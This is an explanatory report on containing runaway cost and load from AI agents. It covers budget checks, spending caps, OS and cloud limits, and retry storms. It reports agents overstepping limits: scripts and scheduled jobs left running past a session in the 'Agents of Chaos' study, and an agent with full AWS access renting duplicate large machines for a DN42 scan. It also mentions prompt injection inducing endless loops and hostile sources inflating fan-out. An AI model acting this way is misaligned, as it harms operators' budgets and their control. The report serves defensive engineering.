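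Prepaid credit caps spending without any billing data, as long as the provider deducts each call promptly and stops serving the customer when the credit runs out. Automatic top-ups remove that cap. Albergotti's credit ran out roughly a hundred times, and each time OpenAI's system bought more. A monthly limit on top-ups restores the cap, and he now advises his readers to set one.

### Checking the budget before each call

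The program that runs the agent is better placed to enforce a spending cap than the billing system, because it handles every model call and can measure its length. The optional spending limit in Anthropic's toolkit is one such cap. Churchill argues that the program should check the budget before each paid call and refuse any call that would exceed it.

Anhaia gives the same advice, but his sample code differs slightly. After each call, it reads the number of tokens from the reply, adds their cost to a running total, and stops the agent if the total has reached the ceiling. The agent can therefore overspend by up to the price of one call. That is a few cents with short contexts, but with a long context and a lot of output it could exceed the entire one-dollar budget in Anhaia's example.

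To check beforehand, a program needs an upper limit on what the next call could cost. It can count the input tokens before sending them, but it doesn't know how much the model will write, so it has to assume the longest output that it allows:

largest possible cost = input tokens × input price + maximum output tokens × output price

With GPT-6 Astra, 50,000 tokens of uncached input cost 50 cents and the maximum output of 4,000 tokens would cost 20 cents, so the program should refuse the call unless at least 70 cents remain in the budget. Storing the text in the cache would add a little more. This estimate is cautious, because a 500-token reply would bring the total to only 52.5 cents. After the reply arrives, the program replaces the estimate with the actual cost.

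The limit on output also matters because a single call can use far more tokens than the question needs. Singh describes prompts that make a reasoning model question its own reasoning at great length, and providers charge for the text a model produces before its answer. A limit on the number of steps doesn't prevent such a call, because the call is only one step.

The budget also has to include everything that costs money. Anhaia's code adds up the price of model tokens but not the fees for paid tools. If most of the ledger agent's $50,000 went to other services, a budget like his would have missed most of the spending.

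Several calls can pass the same budget check at once and together exceed the budget. Suppose a group of agents shares a budget of $10 and has spent $9.50. Twenty calls, each costing 40 cents, are ready at the same moment. The program checks each call against the $9.50 already spent and allows it because the total would be only $9.90. All twenty go through, and the group ends up spending $17.50. This is a race condition, in which the result depends on the timing of overlapping operations. The program can prevent it by checking the budget and reserving the money in one operation that no other call can interrupt. The first call then raises the total to $9.90, and the program refuses the second because it would bring the total to $10.30.

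This flaw costs much less than late billing data. If each of the ledger agent's calls took 30 seconds, about 125 would have been in progress at any time, costing about $420 in total. Even a check that ignored calls in progress would have stopped the agent within several hundred dollars of its cap, as long as the program added the cost of each call when it finished.

A budget that resets with each run has the same weakness as a step limit inside the part that repeats. Anhaia's code creates a new one-dollar budget whenever an agent starts. If one of the agent's tools is another agent that runs the same code, the second agent gets its own dollar, and its spending isn't counted in the first agent's total. Two agents that keep starting each other could therefore spend any amount without any run exceeding its budget. A single budget shared by every agent working on the task would stop them.

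### What a cap costs in unfinished work

A cap can also stop an agent that would have succeeded. *Aegis* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) examined 142 failed runs by three OpenAI models on five kinds of task, with a limit of 20 turns and 20,000 tokens per task. With GPT-4.1, exhausted limits accounted for 45 percent of failures in a workload of retail returns and exchanges, and 83 percent in a customer-records workload.

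These percentages come from small numbers of tasks. The limits ended five of the 11 failed retail tasks and five of the six failed tasks with customer records. There were 30 tasks of each kind, so the limits stopped one in six of each.

The agents were mostly slow or wordy, and the researchers don't describe them as stuck. In the customer-records workload, one tool returned a long list, in one case with over 200 entries, which the model had to write out again as input for a tool that calculated an average. In the retail workload, the agents used up their turns on long conversations with customers and repeated calls for product data. Song and colleagues had checked that every task could be solved within the limits, but that didn't mean the agents would usually finish in 20 turns.

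They then changed the tools but kept the spending limits. When an agent asked for the list, for example, the system also calculated the average, so the model no longer had to copy the entries. Removing unnecessary steps like this led to correct answers on three of the five tasks in each workload that had previously run out of budget.

In a third workload, on medical records, the same approach increased the number of exhausted runs from zero to four. Before the change, agents had often stopped early because they didn't detect that a tool had returned only some of a patient's records. With better information, they retrieved more of the records, and some reached the token limit. Costs rose by 29 to 33 percent, but more tasks succeeded. A run may be cheap because the agent stopped too soon, so operators who tighten a cap because most runs are cheap may be basing it on failed runs.

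Song and colleagues didn't try higher limits, so their experiment doesn't show how many of the ten stopped tasks would have succeeded under them. Their limits were also much tighter than needed to prevent large bills. At GPT-6 Astra's price, 20,000 input tokens cost 20 cents. A $5 cap would allow 25 times as much input and would still have cut Albergotti's bill by 99 percent, if he had not restarted the agent.

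Amazon's method for choosing timeouts could help set such a cap. An operator would decide what share of successful runs it is willing to interrupt, perhaps one in a thousand, and then find the cost that this share of past successful runs exceeded. The records have to come from runs with a much higher cap or none, because there is no way to tell whether a run stopped at $2 would have succeeded at $3.

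A run that reaches its spending cap costs the full amount and may produce nothing useful. If the user or a scheduling program restarts it from the beginning, the agent may spend the same amount again. Twenty restarts that each reach a $5 cap cost $100, so the task or the day needs a cap as well as each run.

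## Agents that start processes, machines and other agents

A spending cap in the agent's program covers only the charges that the program can count. An agent can use one shell command to start a script that keeps running after the agent's last reply. It can use one request to a cloud provider to rent machines whose hourly charges never enter the program's running total. It can also start other agents, each with its own steps and context. The agent's own loop may be short in all of these cases, so its step count can look normal while resource use continues or grows elsewhere.

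### Scripts and jobs left running

*Agents of Chaos*, the study that produced Ash's two endless scripts, ran six agents for two weeks in February 2026. Each had its own virtual machine with 20 gigabytes of disk space, an email account, access to the chat service Discord and an unrestricted command line, in some cases with administrator rights. Twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave. The agents' software could start a run without a human message, through either a "heartbeat" every 30 minutes or a scheduled job. Both mechanisms were unreliable during the study, and the agents rarely used them unless someone told them to.

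The researchers tried four times to trap agents in a loop. They first asked Ash to keep checking its files for recent changes until it found none. Ash checked at increasing intervals, declared the files stable after about three minutes and stopped. They then asked it to write the time of its latest check into a file and to watch that file for staleness, so that every check would change the file. Ash handed this task to the two scripts. When the researchers asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to kill later, but it left the scripts running and offered to build a more scalable version.

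Ash properly completed a request that had an end condition, but left scripts running after one that did not. The missing end condition may explain the scripts better than any tendency of the model to loop, since a human administrator asked to watch a file might also leave a monitor running. The case study does not report how much processor time or memory the scripts used. A script that sleeps for a minute between checks uses almost nothing, while one that checks without pausing can keep a processor core fully busy.

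In the third attempt, Ash and another agent, Flux, compared notes on Discord until Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself. That exchange ended after about six minutes. In the fourth, the researchers told the two agents to answer each other's messages with their thoughts and a follow-up question. The first version of *Agents of Chaos* reported that this conversation lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The revised version drops the token figure and corrects the duration to about one hour on 8 February, after which the agents stopped their own relay jobs. The study ended on 17 February, nine days after the relay began, so the first version may have counted the rest of the study as part of the conversation.

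The owner panicked and took down Flux over a separate, earlier accident, an exchange that wasn't really a loop either. The researchers later found that every few messages, a user had prompted the agents to write more.

A total of 60,000 tokens would have been very little for nine days. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, they cost 60 cents as input or $3 as output. An agent that starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step sends 56,000 tokens in seven steps. If the heartbeats had been working, they would have used far more tokens than the reported conversation. A heartbeat every 30 minutes makes 432 in nine days, and at 5,000 tokens each, a single agent would send 2.16 million tokens, mainly to report that nothing needed attention.

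During the relay, Flux also created a scheduled job with no end date that checked for new messages from Ash. It is unclear from the revised account whether Flux stopped this job along with the others. A step limit on the original run could not have stopped the job. An agent creates such a job with one tool call, and its run then ends normally. A separate program, the scheduler, keeps starting the job at each appointed time. If the job is a plain script, there are no agent steps to count. If it starts the agent again, the new run's step count begins at zero. A job that runs every minute, with a limit of ten steps per run, can take 14,400 steps a day without any run exceeding its limit.

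An agent can also leave data behind. When a researcher asked two other agents, Doug and Mira, to remember all their conversations with her, each created a file that grew with every exchange. She then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth the mail server stopped working properly. Neither agent warned its owner. Ten such attachments take up only half a percent of one agent's disk space, so the mail server probably reached its own limit. The same emails could have filled a mailbox that no agent used, so the growing memory files are the more relevant finding.

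### Five machines to scan a hobby network

In May 2026 an agent ran up a bill of $6,531.30 at Amazon Web Services in about a day. *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* (Lan Tian, 2026) describes the case from the perspective of DN42, a hobby network whose members practise the techniques used to connect the internet's main networks. On 9 May the agent asked DN42's administrators to register it so that it could index the network. It mentioned a deadline the following week, when the key to its user's Amazon account would expire.

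According to InfoQ, the agent had full access to that account. It chose five machines with 48 virtual processors each, plus load balancers and Lambda functions, to scan at 20 gigabits a second with spare capacity in case something failed. Most DN42 members run small rented servers, and people discussing the case estimated that one costing $5 a month could have done the job. The operator noticed the problem when the charge reached their card. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

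The oversized machines were only part of the cost. The agent also kept reapplying its template, a file describing the whole set of machines and services, which created duplicate sets. The bill averages $272 an hour over 24 hours. If each large machine cost about $2 an hour, the original five would account for only $10 of that. The rest would have come from the duplicates, the other services and data traffic, though InfoQ doesn't break down the bill. The network's members also added to the bill by trying to waste the agent's outgoing traffic, according to Lan Tian.

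The agent may have reapplied the template because a deployment had failed, which would be a retry, or because it was revising its design, which would be new work started without removing the old. Either way, the missing safeguard was idempotence. Applying such a template again under the same name normally updates the existing set, so the duplicates suggest that the agent used a new name each time. A program that fixed the name in advance would have prevented the duplicates, but it would not have stopped the agent from choosing five large machines.

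The key's expiry date would have been little help, because an expired key prevents new requests but machines that are already running keep costing money. At the first day's average rate, a week would have cost about $45,700. The operator reportedly concluded that "next time a better agent is needed". A better agent might well have chosen a smaller machine, but it would have had the same unlimited access.

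### A source that keeps supplying topics

An agent's research can grow beyond the original question when each result suggests more things to look up. Forcepoint simulated a hostile version of this, in which an agent without limits made 500 tool calls and an agent with limits made one. Singh told SC Media that every result from the simulated source contained an inflated list of related topics, and the agent had instructions to investigate related topics. Forcepoint calls this "agent-tool fan-out". Fan-out is the number of further calls, processes or agents that one request starts.

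Suppose each result lists five new topics and the agent follows them all. Each call removes one topic from the list of open questions and adds five, so the list grows by four. After 500 calls, 2,001 topics are still waiting. More generally, let *m* be the average number of new topics that the agent follows up after each call. If *m* is below 1, a search that starts from one topic ends by itself after an average of

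1 ÷ (1 − *m*)

calls. That makes 5 calls when *m* is 0.8 and 20 when it is 0.95. When *m* is 1 or more, the average is infinite. An attacker therefore doesn't need an endless list on every page, only enough plausible suggestions to keep the average at 1 or above.

Forcepoint set the ceiling of 500 calls itself, so the simulation shows only that nothing ended the unlimited agent's search before that point. With a real source, the material might run out, or the model might recognize the padding and stop. If neither happens, each further call adds to the cost, which could rise orders of magnitude above the simulated $10, as Singh warns.

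The other agent's single call is also hard to interpret, because one run with three limits in place isn't enough to tell which of them was necessary. If the automatic stop for excessive fan-out depended on the length of the first list, a legitimate survey article with fifty references might also trigger it.

According to *Agents of Chaos*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) induced endless action loops in agents with over 80 percent success by placing instructions in text that the model reads, a technique called prompt injection.

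### Helpers that start helpers

An agent can divide its work among helper agents, and a helper may be able to start helpers of its own. The DN42 agent reportedly started one to join the network's chat channel, according to *AI agent bankrupted their operator while trying to scan DN42*, a Korean summary of the case. If every agent starts *b* helpers, down to a depth of *k* levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is

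1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*<sup>*k*</sup> = (*b*<sup>*k*+1</sup> − 1) ÷ (*b* − 1)

With *b* = 5 and *k* = 3, this is 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents.

| Helpers started by each agent | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

With a limit of 20 steps each, these 156 agents can take 3,120 steps in total. If each agent starts with 5,000 tokens and adds 1,000 per step, its uncached input over 20 steps costs $2.90 at GPT-6 Astra's price. The whole group costs about $452, and the first agent accounts for less than 1 percent of that.

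Since 125 of the 156 agents are at the lowest level, reducing the depth by one removes four fifths of the total. A depth limit works only if each agent's program passes the current depth to the helpers it starts, as mail servers pass on a hop count. A helper started through a shell command may have no record of its depth. A limit on the total number of agents per task is safer because it doesn't depend on how the helpers branch, but every program that can start an agent has to check the same count.

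Agents that start other agents multiply like a fork bomb, a program that starts copies of itself, each of which does the same, unless there is a limit on how many agents can run or how deeply they can be nested. If the number of copies doubles every round, there are more than a million after twenty rounds, though an ordinary machine runs out of memory or process slots long before that.

Fork bombs grow much faster than groups of agents. A program can copy itself in less than a millisecond, so it may fill a machine before anyone can type a command to stop it. An agent usually has to wait seconds for the model's reply before it can start a helper, which gives an operator more time to react. But the helpers may be harder to notice, because they can all run inside one process on the local machine while the provider's servers do the computing. As a result, 156 of them may cost hundreds of dollars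 without slowing that machine down.

### Limits in the operating system

On Linux, an administrator can limit how many processes one user may run, and attempts to start more will fail. This keeps a fork bomb from taking every process slot, although the existing copies continue to run. The limit would not have stopped Ash, because two scripts fit under any practical limit. Linux counts every thread towards the limit, so 156 helpers with a thread each would count as 156, but helpers that share a single thread would count as one. The limit also doesn't apply to users with full administrator rights, which some of the agents in *Agents of Chaos* had. When a process fails to start because of the limit, the error message is typically "Resource temporarily unavailable", and a model that reads it may try again.

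When a group of processes needs more memory than its limit allows, the system kills at least one of them. This protects other programs from a script whose memory use keeps growing, but a small script that sleeps between checks can run for years without reaching the limit.

Stopping the agent doesn't necessarily stop its scripts, because child processes can outlive the program that started them. Linux can send a stop signal to a whole process group, but a script can leave the group by starting its own session, as background programs often do. Control groups, which containers use, are harder to leave because every new process joins its parent's control group and stays there unless someone with sufficient rights moves it. An operator who runs the agent in a container can therefore stop all its scripts by stopping the container.

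A scheduled job can run again after the operator stops its container. If the scheduler runs outside the container, it starts the job again at the next scheduled time. If the scheduler runs inside, it stops too, but the job's entry may remain on disk, in which case the job resumes when someone restarts the container. The operator therefore has to delete the entry as well as stop the container.

An expiry time suits Ash's scripts better than a limit on number or size, because their only fault was that they never ended. Linux has a command that runs a program and stops it after a chosen time, and a scheduler could refuse any entry without an end date. Anyone who wanted a permanent monitor would have to renew it. However, the software that runs the agent has to impose the expiry, because an agent with unrestricted command-line access can start a script without one.

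### Limits in the cloud account

Limits on the agent's own computer don't apply to machines that it rents elsewhere, so the cloud account needs its own limits. One such limit is a quota, which caps how much of a resource an account can use at one time. The five machines in the DN42 case had a total of 240 virtual processors, so a quota of 240 would have allowed the first set of machines and blocked those in every duplicate set. A quota of 40 would not have allowed even one of the five.

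Schmidt, a cloud consultant whose advice InfoQ reports, recommends a rule that blocks expensive types of machine. InfoQ adds that each agent's work should have its own account, where such a rule doesn't interfere with anything else. The rule doesn't limit the number of small machines, so it needs a quota beside it. Together, they limit the rental bill without waiting for billing data:

largest rental bill = machines allowed × highest hourly price × hours until someone stops them

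If an agent is limited to ten machines at one cent an hour each, the machines can cost at most $2.40 a day. Data traffic and other services need their own limits. The operator has to keep these limits outside the agent's control, because an agent with full access to an account may be able to request a higher quota.

Expiry times prevent machines from accumulating. If an agent creates *r* sets of machines an hour and each set lasts *T* hours, about *rT* sets exist at any time. An agent that creates a set every ten minutes would have 144 after a day without expiry, but only about six if each lasted an hour. Spending on those six would continue until someone stopped the agent, so an expiry time limits the rate of spending but not the total. The program that deletes expired machines has to run separately from the agent, because once the agent has finished, there may be nobody who knows the machines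 exist.

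## When agents' requests and retries overload a shared service

A group of agents can overload the server that runs their model even if every agent stays within its own limits on steps, spending and processes. When the server falls behind, requests time out and the software beneath the agents resends them, often without involving the model. These are ordinary retries of identical requests, so researchers can test the comparison with retry storms directly. In *Cancellation Is Not Enough*, Zhang and Wang (2026) tested it on vLLM, a widely used program for running language models on a server, and found that retries alone can keep vLLM from recovering after a short surge.

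### A short surge and a lasting overload

Zhang and Wang tested three open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Qwen3-14B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each running alone on one Nvidia H100 processor. They first measured how many calls a second the engine could finish with each model. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct received 3.39 calls a second, its queue grew by 0.61 calls a second, so the engine could finish about 2.78 calls a second. Prompts averaged 12,000 tokens and answers about 400.

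In each run, new calls arrived at 0.6 times capacity for two minutes, at 2.7 times capacity for 107 seconds, and then at 0.6 times capacity again for twelve minutes. Each client waited up to 120 seconds for a complete answer. If it didn't get one, it closed the connection, paused for up to three seconds and sent the same call again. It retried up to three times, whereas OpenAI's Python library retries up to twice by default.

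During the surge, calls exceed what the engine can finish by 1.7 times its capacity. After 107 seconds, the queue holds

1.7 × 107 ≈ 182 seconds

of work. A call that arrives at the end of the surge would have to wait about three minutes, but its client leaves after two. Once the surge is over, the engine has 0.4 of its capacity to spare, which is enough to clear the backlog in 182 ÷ 0.4 = 455 seconds if nobody retries. If every attempt times out, however, each call reaches the engine four times, and the load becomes

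4 × 0.6 = 2.4 times capacity

This meets the earlier condition for vulnerability, because 0.6 < 1 < 2.4.

The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Cancellation means the engine stops working on a call when its client disconnects. Zhang and Wang counted a call as answered if the full reply arrived within 14 minutes. They counted service as recovered once the engine was again answering nearly all new calls within two minutes.

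| Retries | Cancellation | Calls made after the surge that got an answer | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | 72–75 percent | 8 to 9 minutes after the surge |
| Off | On | 89–91 percent | 6 minutes after the surge |
| On | Off | None | Not within 12 minutes |
| On | On | 13–15 percent | Not within 12 minutes |

With retries on and cancellation off, the engine accepted 2.33 to 2.47 times as much work as it could finish, close to the predicted 2.4. It finished work at 95 to 98 percent of its capacity, but none of the answers reached a client that had called since the surge. The other two models also answered none of these calls. With retries and cancellation on, they answered 28 to 38 percent, but service did not recover. All three models recovered whenever retries were off.

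The outcome also depended on the size of the surge. A surge of 1.5 times capacity leaves about 54 seconds of work in the queue, well within the deadline, and all three models recovered from it in four minutes despite retries. A surge of twice the capacity leaves about 107 seconds of work, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not recover from it, though the other two models did. Zhang and Wang ran each combination only once and don't claim an exact boundary, but the pattern suggests that the loop starts when the backlog approaches the clients' deadline. By that reasoning, if clients waited ten minutes, the loop would start only when the backlog reached about ten minutes.

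### Why cancelling abandoned calls was not enough

Promptly cancelling requests that clients have abandoned may not be enough to keep an engine doing useful work. In the runs that Zhang and Wang traced in detail, every recorded cancellation reached the engine within half a second of the client's departure, yet the engine finished less than 1 percent of the work it had capacity for.

The order of the queue explains this. With retries on, about 6.7 attempts arrive every second, and nearly all stay in the queue until their clients give up after 120 seconds. The queue therefore holds about 6.7 × 120 = 800 attempts, and an attempt reaches the front just as its time runs out. The retries that the engine did start typically had less than half a second left. The engine began reading the prompt, then cancelled the work when the client disconnected, and within three seconds the client sent the call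 to the back of the queue again. Zhang and Wang describe the timing they measured as consistent with this loop, but they did not test the loop separately by changing only the timing.

An engine has to process the whole prompt before it can write an answer, and between 84 and 85 percent of the prompt tokens it computed belonged to attempts it later cancelled. About half of those tokens were in batches that it had already sent to the processor and could not recall. When Zhang and Wang cut the maximum batch from 8,192 tokens to 2,048, that share fell to about a quarter. The share of calls answered after the surge rose from about 15 to about 23 percent, but service still did not recover. Retries took as much computation as first attempts, because the cache held only the 2,000 opening tokens that all the prompts had in common.

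A monitoring program could easily miss the waste. vLLM's counter of processed prompt tokens includes a prompt only once the first token of the answer appears. With the larger batches, it left out about half of the prompt tokens computed over a whole run, and 86 to 94 percent of those computed in the last four of the twelve minutes after the surge. An autoscaler that relied on this counter could treat a saturated server as idle, as Slack's did when it used processor time to measure demand.

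### Refusing retries or attaching them to running work

Zhang and Wang placed a proxy, a program that relays calls and answers, between the clients and the engine. The proxy can keep retries from adding work by refusing them (a form of load shedding) or by attaching them to work already in progress.

A retry budget refuses retries above a set limit. The proxy followed Google's guidance and allowed retries only up to 10 percent of first attempts in the last minute, so an ordinary load of 0.6 times capacity could grow only to about 0.66. It refused about 94 percent of retries, and service recovered with all three models. But about half of the calls made during the surge got an answer, the same share as with no remedy. The proxy sent each refused client a wait time, and a client gave up if that was more than two minutes.

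To attach a retry, the proxy looks for an earlier attempt at the same call that the engine is still working on. If it finds one, it connects the client to that attempt and passes on the answer from the beginning, so the engine processes each call only once, however often the client retries. In effect, the client can wait up to eight minutes instead of two without losing its place in the queue, which is longer than the backlog of about three minutes. The proxy attached over 99 percent of retries, and every call from the surge onward got an answer. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nearly half of the answers to surge calls took more than two minutes.

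Attaching retries to calls already in progress conflicts with immediate cancellation. If the engine drops a call as soon as the client disconnects, the retry has no call to attach to. With both measures on, no retries attached, the engine cancelled about 6,200 attempts in each run, and service did not recover. When the proxy waited ten seconds before cancelling, 99.6 percent of retries attached and every call got an answer. All the clients returned within those ten seconds, so the proxy never cancelled anything. The experiment therefore did not test how well delayed cancellation stops work for clients that never return.

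Each remedy in the next table restored service with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but they differed in how many of the surge calls they saved.

| Remedy | Cancellation | Surge calls that got an answer |
|---|---|---|
| None (service did not recover) | Off | 51–53 percent |
| Retry budget | Off | 51–54 percent |
| Retry budget | Immediate | 51–53 percent |
| Attaching retries | Off | All |
| Attaching retries | After 10 seconds | All |
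| Engine accepts at most 100 calls | Off | 41 percent |
| Proxy passes on at most 100 calls, newest first | Immediate | 93–94 percent |

Limiting the engine to 100 calls gave the quickest recovery that the researchers' definition allowed, but it lost 477 calls in each run, almost all of them from the surge. A client that the engine refuses retries within three seconds, so it can use up all four attempts before the surge passes. With a limit of 338 calls, about as many as the engine can finish in two minutes, service recovered in only one of two runs. Amazon uses a similar limit in Bedrock, its service for access to AI models. According to Zhang and Wang, Bedrock stops accepting requests for a queue that has grown too long, partly to prevent the retries that long waits would cause.

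Limiting the calls that the proxy passed on restored service when the proxy took the newest calls first, but not when it took them in order of arrival, even if it also refused calls that it expected to miss their deadline. With newest-first order, the engine starts on calls that have most of their time left. If a call times out at the back of the queue, its retry counts as new and goes to the front. Facebook's services also switch to newest-first order once a queue forms, because the user behind the oldest request may already have left.

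The best remedy depends on whether a late answer is still useful. In tests with cancellation, the service answered 99 percent of later calls (those made more than two minutes after the surge) within two minutes under the retry budget. Under attaching with delayed cancellation, it answered 89 percent that quickly and the rest late. An agent partway through a long task usually can't continue without the answer, and a lost call may waste all the steps the agent has already completed. Zhang and Wang therefore recommend attaching for agents, and refusing retries where users would rather have no answer than a late one.

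A proxy can also combine a retry budget with a check for running work, but it should check for running work first. In that order, the proxy refused no retries and every call got an answer. When it checked the budget first, it refused more than 1,100 retries per run, over half of them for calls the engine was still working on, and 77 to 146 later calls never got an answer.

Unlike a budget, attaching requires all attempts at a call to have the same identifier and to reach the same proxy, or proxies that share their records. OpenAI's Python library marks each retry with a count but doesn't add an identifier, so the developer has to supply one. If the library gives up and the agent's program starts the step again, the new call will normally have a new identifier, and the engine will process it from the beginning.

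Across all 137 runs, service recovered only when the proxy created less work for the engine than the engine could finish. The number of client attempts did not distinguish the runs that recovered from those that didn't, because refused and attached retries add almost nothing to the engine's load. One run failed to recover at 98 percent of capacity, so staying below capacity is not always enough.

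These results come from one version of vLLM on one type of processor, with random text as prompts and a single retry policy. Most combinations of settings had only two to four runs. The most important limitation for agents is that new calls arrived on schedule whether or not the engine had answered earlier ones, unlike calls from a single agent that waits for each answer.

### How far waiting limits the load

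An agent that makes one model call at a time can have only one call in the queue. If *N* such agents share a server that finishes *C* calls a second, the longest wait is about

*N* ÷ *C*

provided the server works through the calls in order and has no abandoned work. At 2.78 calls a second, 100 agents would wait at most 36 seconds even if they all called at once. It would take about 334 agents to push the wait to 120 seconds, so a smaller group could slow its members down but not make their calls time out.

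Fewer agents are needed to reach the limit if they make calls in parallel. If each agent can have four calls in progress, 84 agents are enough. Agents that start helpers also multiply the calls. Three of the 156-agent groups described earlier would together exceed the limit, although two would not.

A large fleet can exceed the limit even if its normal load is modest. Suppose 1,000 agents share the server and each makes one call every ten minutes on average. They send 1.67 calls a second, which is 0.6 times the server's capacity, as in Zhang and Wang's experiment. If the server goes down and all the agents are waiting when it returns, it receives 1,000 calls at once, or six minutes of work. It answers about 334 within the deadline, and the other 666 time out.

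If the server keeps the 666 abandoned calls in its queue, the retries wait behind four more minutes of useless work and time out as well. If the agents start over whenever their attempts run out, they can send up to 1,000 attempts every 120 seconds, or 8.3 a second, which is three times what the server can finish. If the server cancels abandoned calls, the 666 retries enter a nearly empty queue, and the server could answer all of them within two more rounds. So cancellation may help waiting agents more than it helped the clients in the experiment. This calculation assumes that the agents make no other calls in the meantime, and Zhang and Wang didn't test clients that wait.

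Fleets also grow when users keep starting new agents. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* by replaying 216 recorded agent runs from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They replayed the runs against Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two H100 processors, using another engine, SGLang. Each agent waited for its previous call and tool action to finish before making its next call, but new agents kept arriving at an average of 3.3 a minute.

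The server recovered within twenty minutes when Lu and colleagues raised the arrival rate by a third for ten minutes, but when they doubled it for the same length of time, the server did not recover in the following hour. The typical wait for the first token of an answer rose from 0.2 seconds to about 60, and agents that arrived in that hour completed 17 runs, compared with 138 without the surge. Before the surge, the engine was using only a twelfth of its prompt-processing capacity.

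This failure depended on the cache, and retries did not contribute to it. In these recordings, 98 percent of the prompt tokens repeated the previous call, and the server normally has most of that text in its cache. During a surge, the active agents' histories no longer all fit, so the server has to process some of them again. This slows calls, and the agents take longer to finish. New agents arrive in the meantime, which further increases the demand for cache space. The share of prompt text found in the cache fell from 95 to 27 percent.

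To check that leftover agents sustained the overload, Lu and colleagues added a ten-minute burst of short runs. When they stopped all the extra runs at the end of the burst, service recovered within two minutes. When they let the extra runs finish on their own, ordinary agents kept accumulating long after the last extra run had ended, and over an hour after the burst there were 2.4 times as many as there would have been without it.

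This metastable failure occurs even though each client waits its turn, so waiting alone doesn't protect a server when agents keep arriving. A retry budget would not help, because there are no retries to limit. Adding cache raises the load the server can survive, and Lu and colleagues also propose limiting how many agents may be active at once and turning some away. On newer processors, a prototype of part of their design achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of the best existing method they tested.

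### What GitHub's outage reports describe

GitHub, which stores code and runs automated jobs for software developers, has published detailed accounts of how growing use by agents has strained its service. In October 2025 it began to expand its capacity tenfold. GitHub (2026) explained in April that by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times its current scale, mainly because the use of agents in software development had accelerated sharply since December. Monthly commits, which are saved changes to code, rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion by the time of GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*.

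Commits are completed work, so their growth reflects more first tries. Each commit can also cause further work inside GitHub. A single pull request, a proposal to change a project, can involve code storage, automated tests, search, notifications and several databases. GitHub's August availability report (2026) describes such an overload on 26 August, when a burst of events during a daily peak saturated a database already near its limit. GitHub said that its shared infrastructure had not kept up with the growth in automated jobs, but did not say how many of those jobs came from agents.

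Other surges in traffic came from sources that GitHub did not identify as agents. GitHub reported in March that during an overload on 9 February, an unintended change had led two popular client applications to send more than ten times their earlier read traffic. A shortened cache lifetime was also adding writes to the same database. The new traffic would have overloaded the database even without retries.

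The overload on 17 August included a retry storm. A new peak in traffic saturated load balancers in one data centre after a component failed to scale up. Delayed replies then triggered a bug that made the widely used code editor VS Code repeat requests to the service that authenticates users of GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot. GitHub (2026) reports that requests to this service rose from a normal 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but the Copilot service did not recover until 21:02.

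The extra four and a half hours fit the pattern of a metastable failure, because the retries continued after the original fault had gone. Under Huang and colleagues' threshold formula, a service whose clients can multiply its traffic tenfold is certain to recover only if its normal load is below a tenth of its capacity. GitHub ended the retry storm by reducing retries in its own gateway and refusing the editor's requests at the load balancers. It then let traffic back in gradually, and has since begun to apply retry limits and budgets between its services.

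GitHub attributes this storm to the editor's retry bug, which sustained part of the overload, and doesn't mention agents as a cause. Agents may still have contributed to the traffic peak that started the outage, since GitHub's availability report for May attributed much of the company's traffic growth to AI-assisted and agent-driven development (GitHub, 2026).

Two other incidents in 2026 look like agent failures but had different causes. On 6 August, the machines that run GitHub's automated jobs received jobs that GitHub had already revoked, and kept trying to claim them instead of taking valid ones. Agents sometimes retry actions that cannot succeed, but a bug in ordinary software caused these retries. In March, faulty credentials made nearly all requests to GitHub's own coding agent fail for over an hour. GitHub's *Issues with Copilot Coding Agent* (2026) mentions "significant retry amplification",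 which could have come from users' programs, GitHub's software or the agents.

None of these GitHub reports shows a retry storm caused by agents. That doesn't rule one out, because a server may be unable to distinguish a retry by an agent's program from one by an editor. The reports do show that the same service had both conditions for one in the same year: clients that retried too much and heavy traffic from agents.

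*ContinuityBench* (2026) describes a retry overload at a model provider during a test. The test sent 100 conversations at once to Google's Gemini as a backup for another provider, and clients that Gemini refused tried again every two seconds. The proxy between the clients and Gemini crashed repeatedly, and the backup remained unusable. *ContinuityBench* gives 15 requests a minute as an example of a rate limit. At that rate, all 100 would have got through in about seven minutes if only accepted requests counted towards the limit. The lasting failure must therefore have had a further cause, such as refused requests also counting towards the limit or the proxy crashes. The similar entry in *FailureAtlas* cites these tests, so it isn't independent evidence.

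GitHub's experience also shows that load shedding depends on refusing the right requests. In February, its engineers lacked switches precise enough to block only the harmful traffic. On 9 April, a limit meant for a single installation of its coding agent mistakenly applied to every user. This delayed about 84 percent of new agent sessions, some for 54 minutes instead of the usual 15 to 40 seconds (GitHub, 2026). A separate bug kept the limit in force after it should have expired, so the outage returned in waves (GitHub, 2026). By August, better overload protection for code storage let GitHub serve 6.4 percent more traffic and cut the longest delays by 78 percent.

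## Backoff, rate limits and circuit breakers when a model decides what to do next

Backoff, rate limits and circuit breakers protect a service only if its clients respond to a refusal by sending fewer requests. Ordinary client software follows fixed rules when it is refused, so engineers can calculate the effect in advance. An agent contains such software too, but many refusals also reach its model as text, and the model then chooses the next action.

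### Waiting longer after each failure

With exponential backoff, a client doubles its wait after each failed attempt, up to a maximum. If *b* is the first wait and *m* the longest wait allowed, the wait before retry *k* is

min(*m*, *b* · 2<sup>*k*−1</sup>)

With a first wait of 1 second and a maximum of 60, the waits are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 seconds, and 60 seconds from then on.

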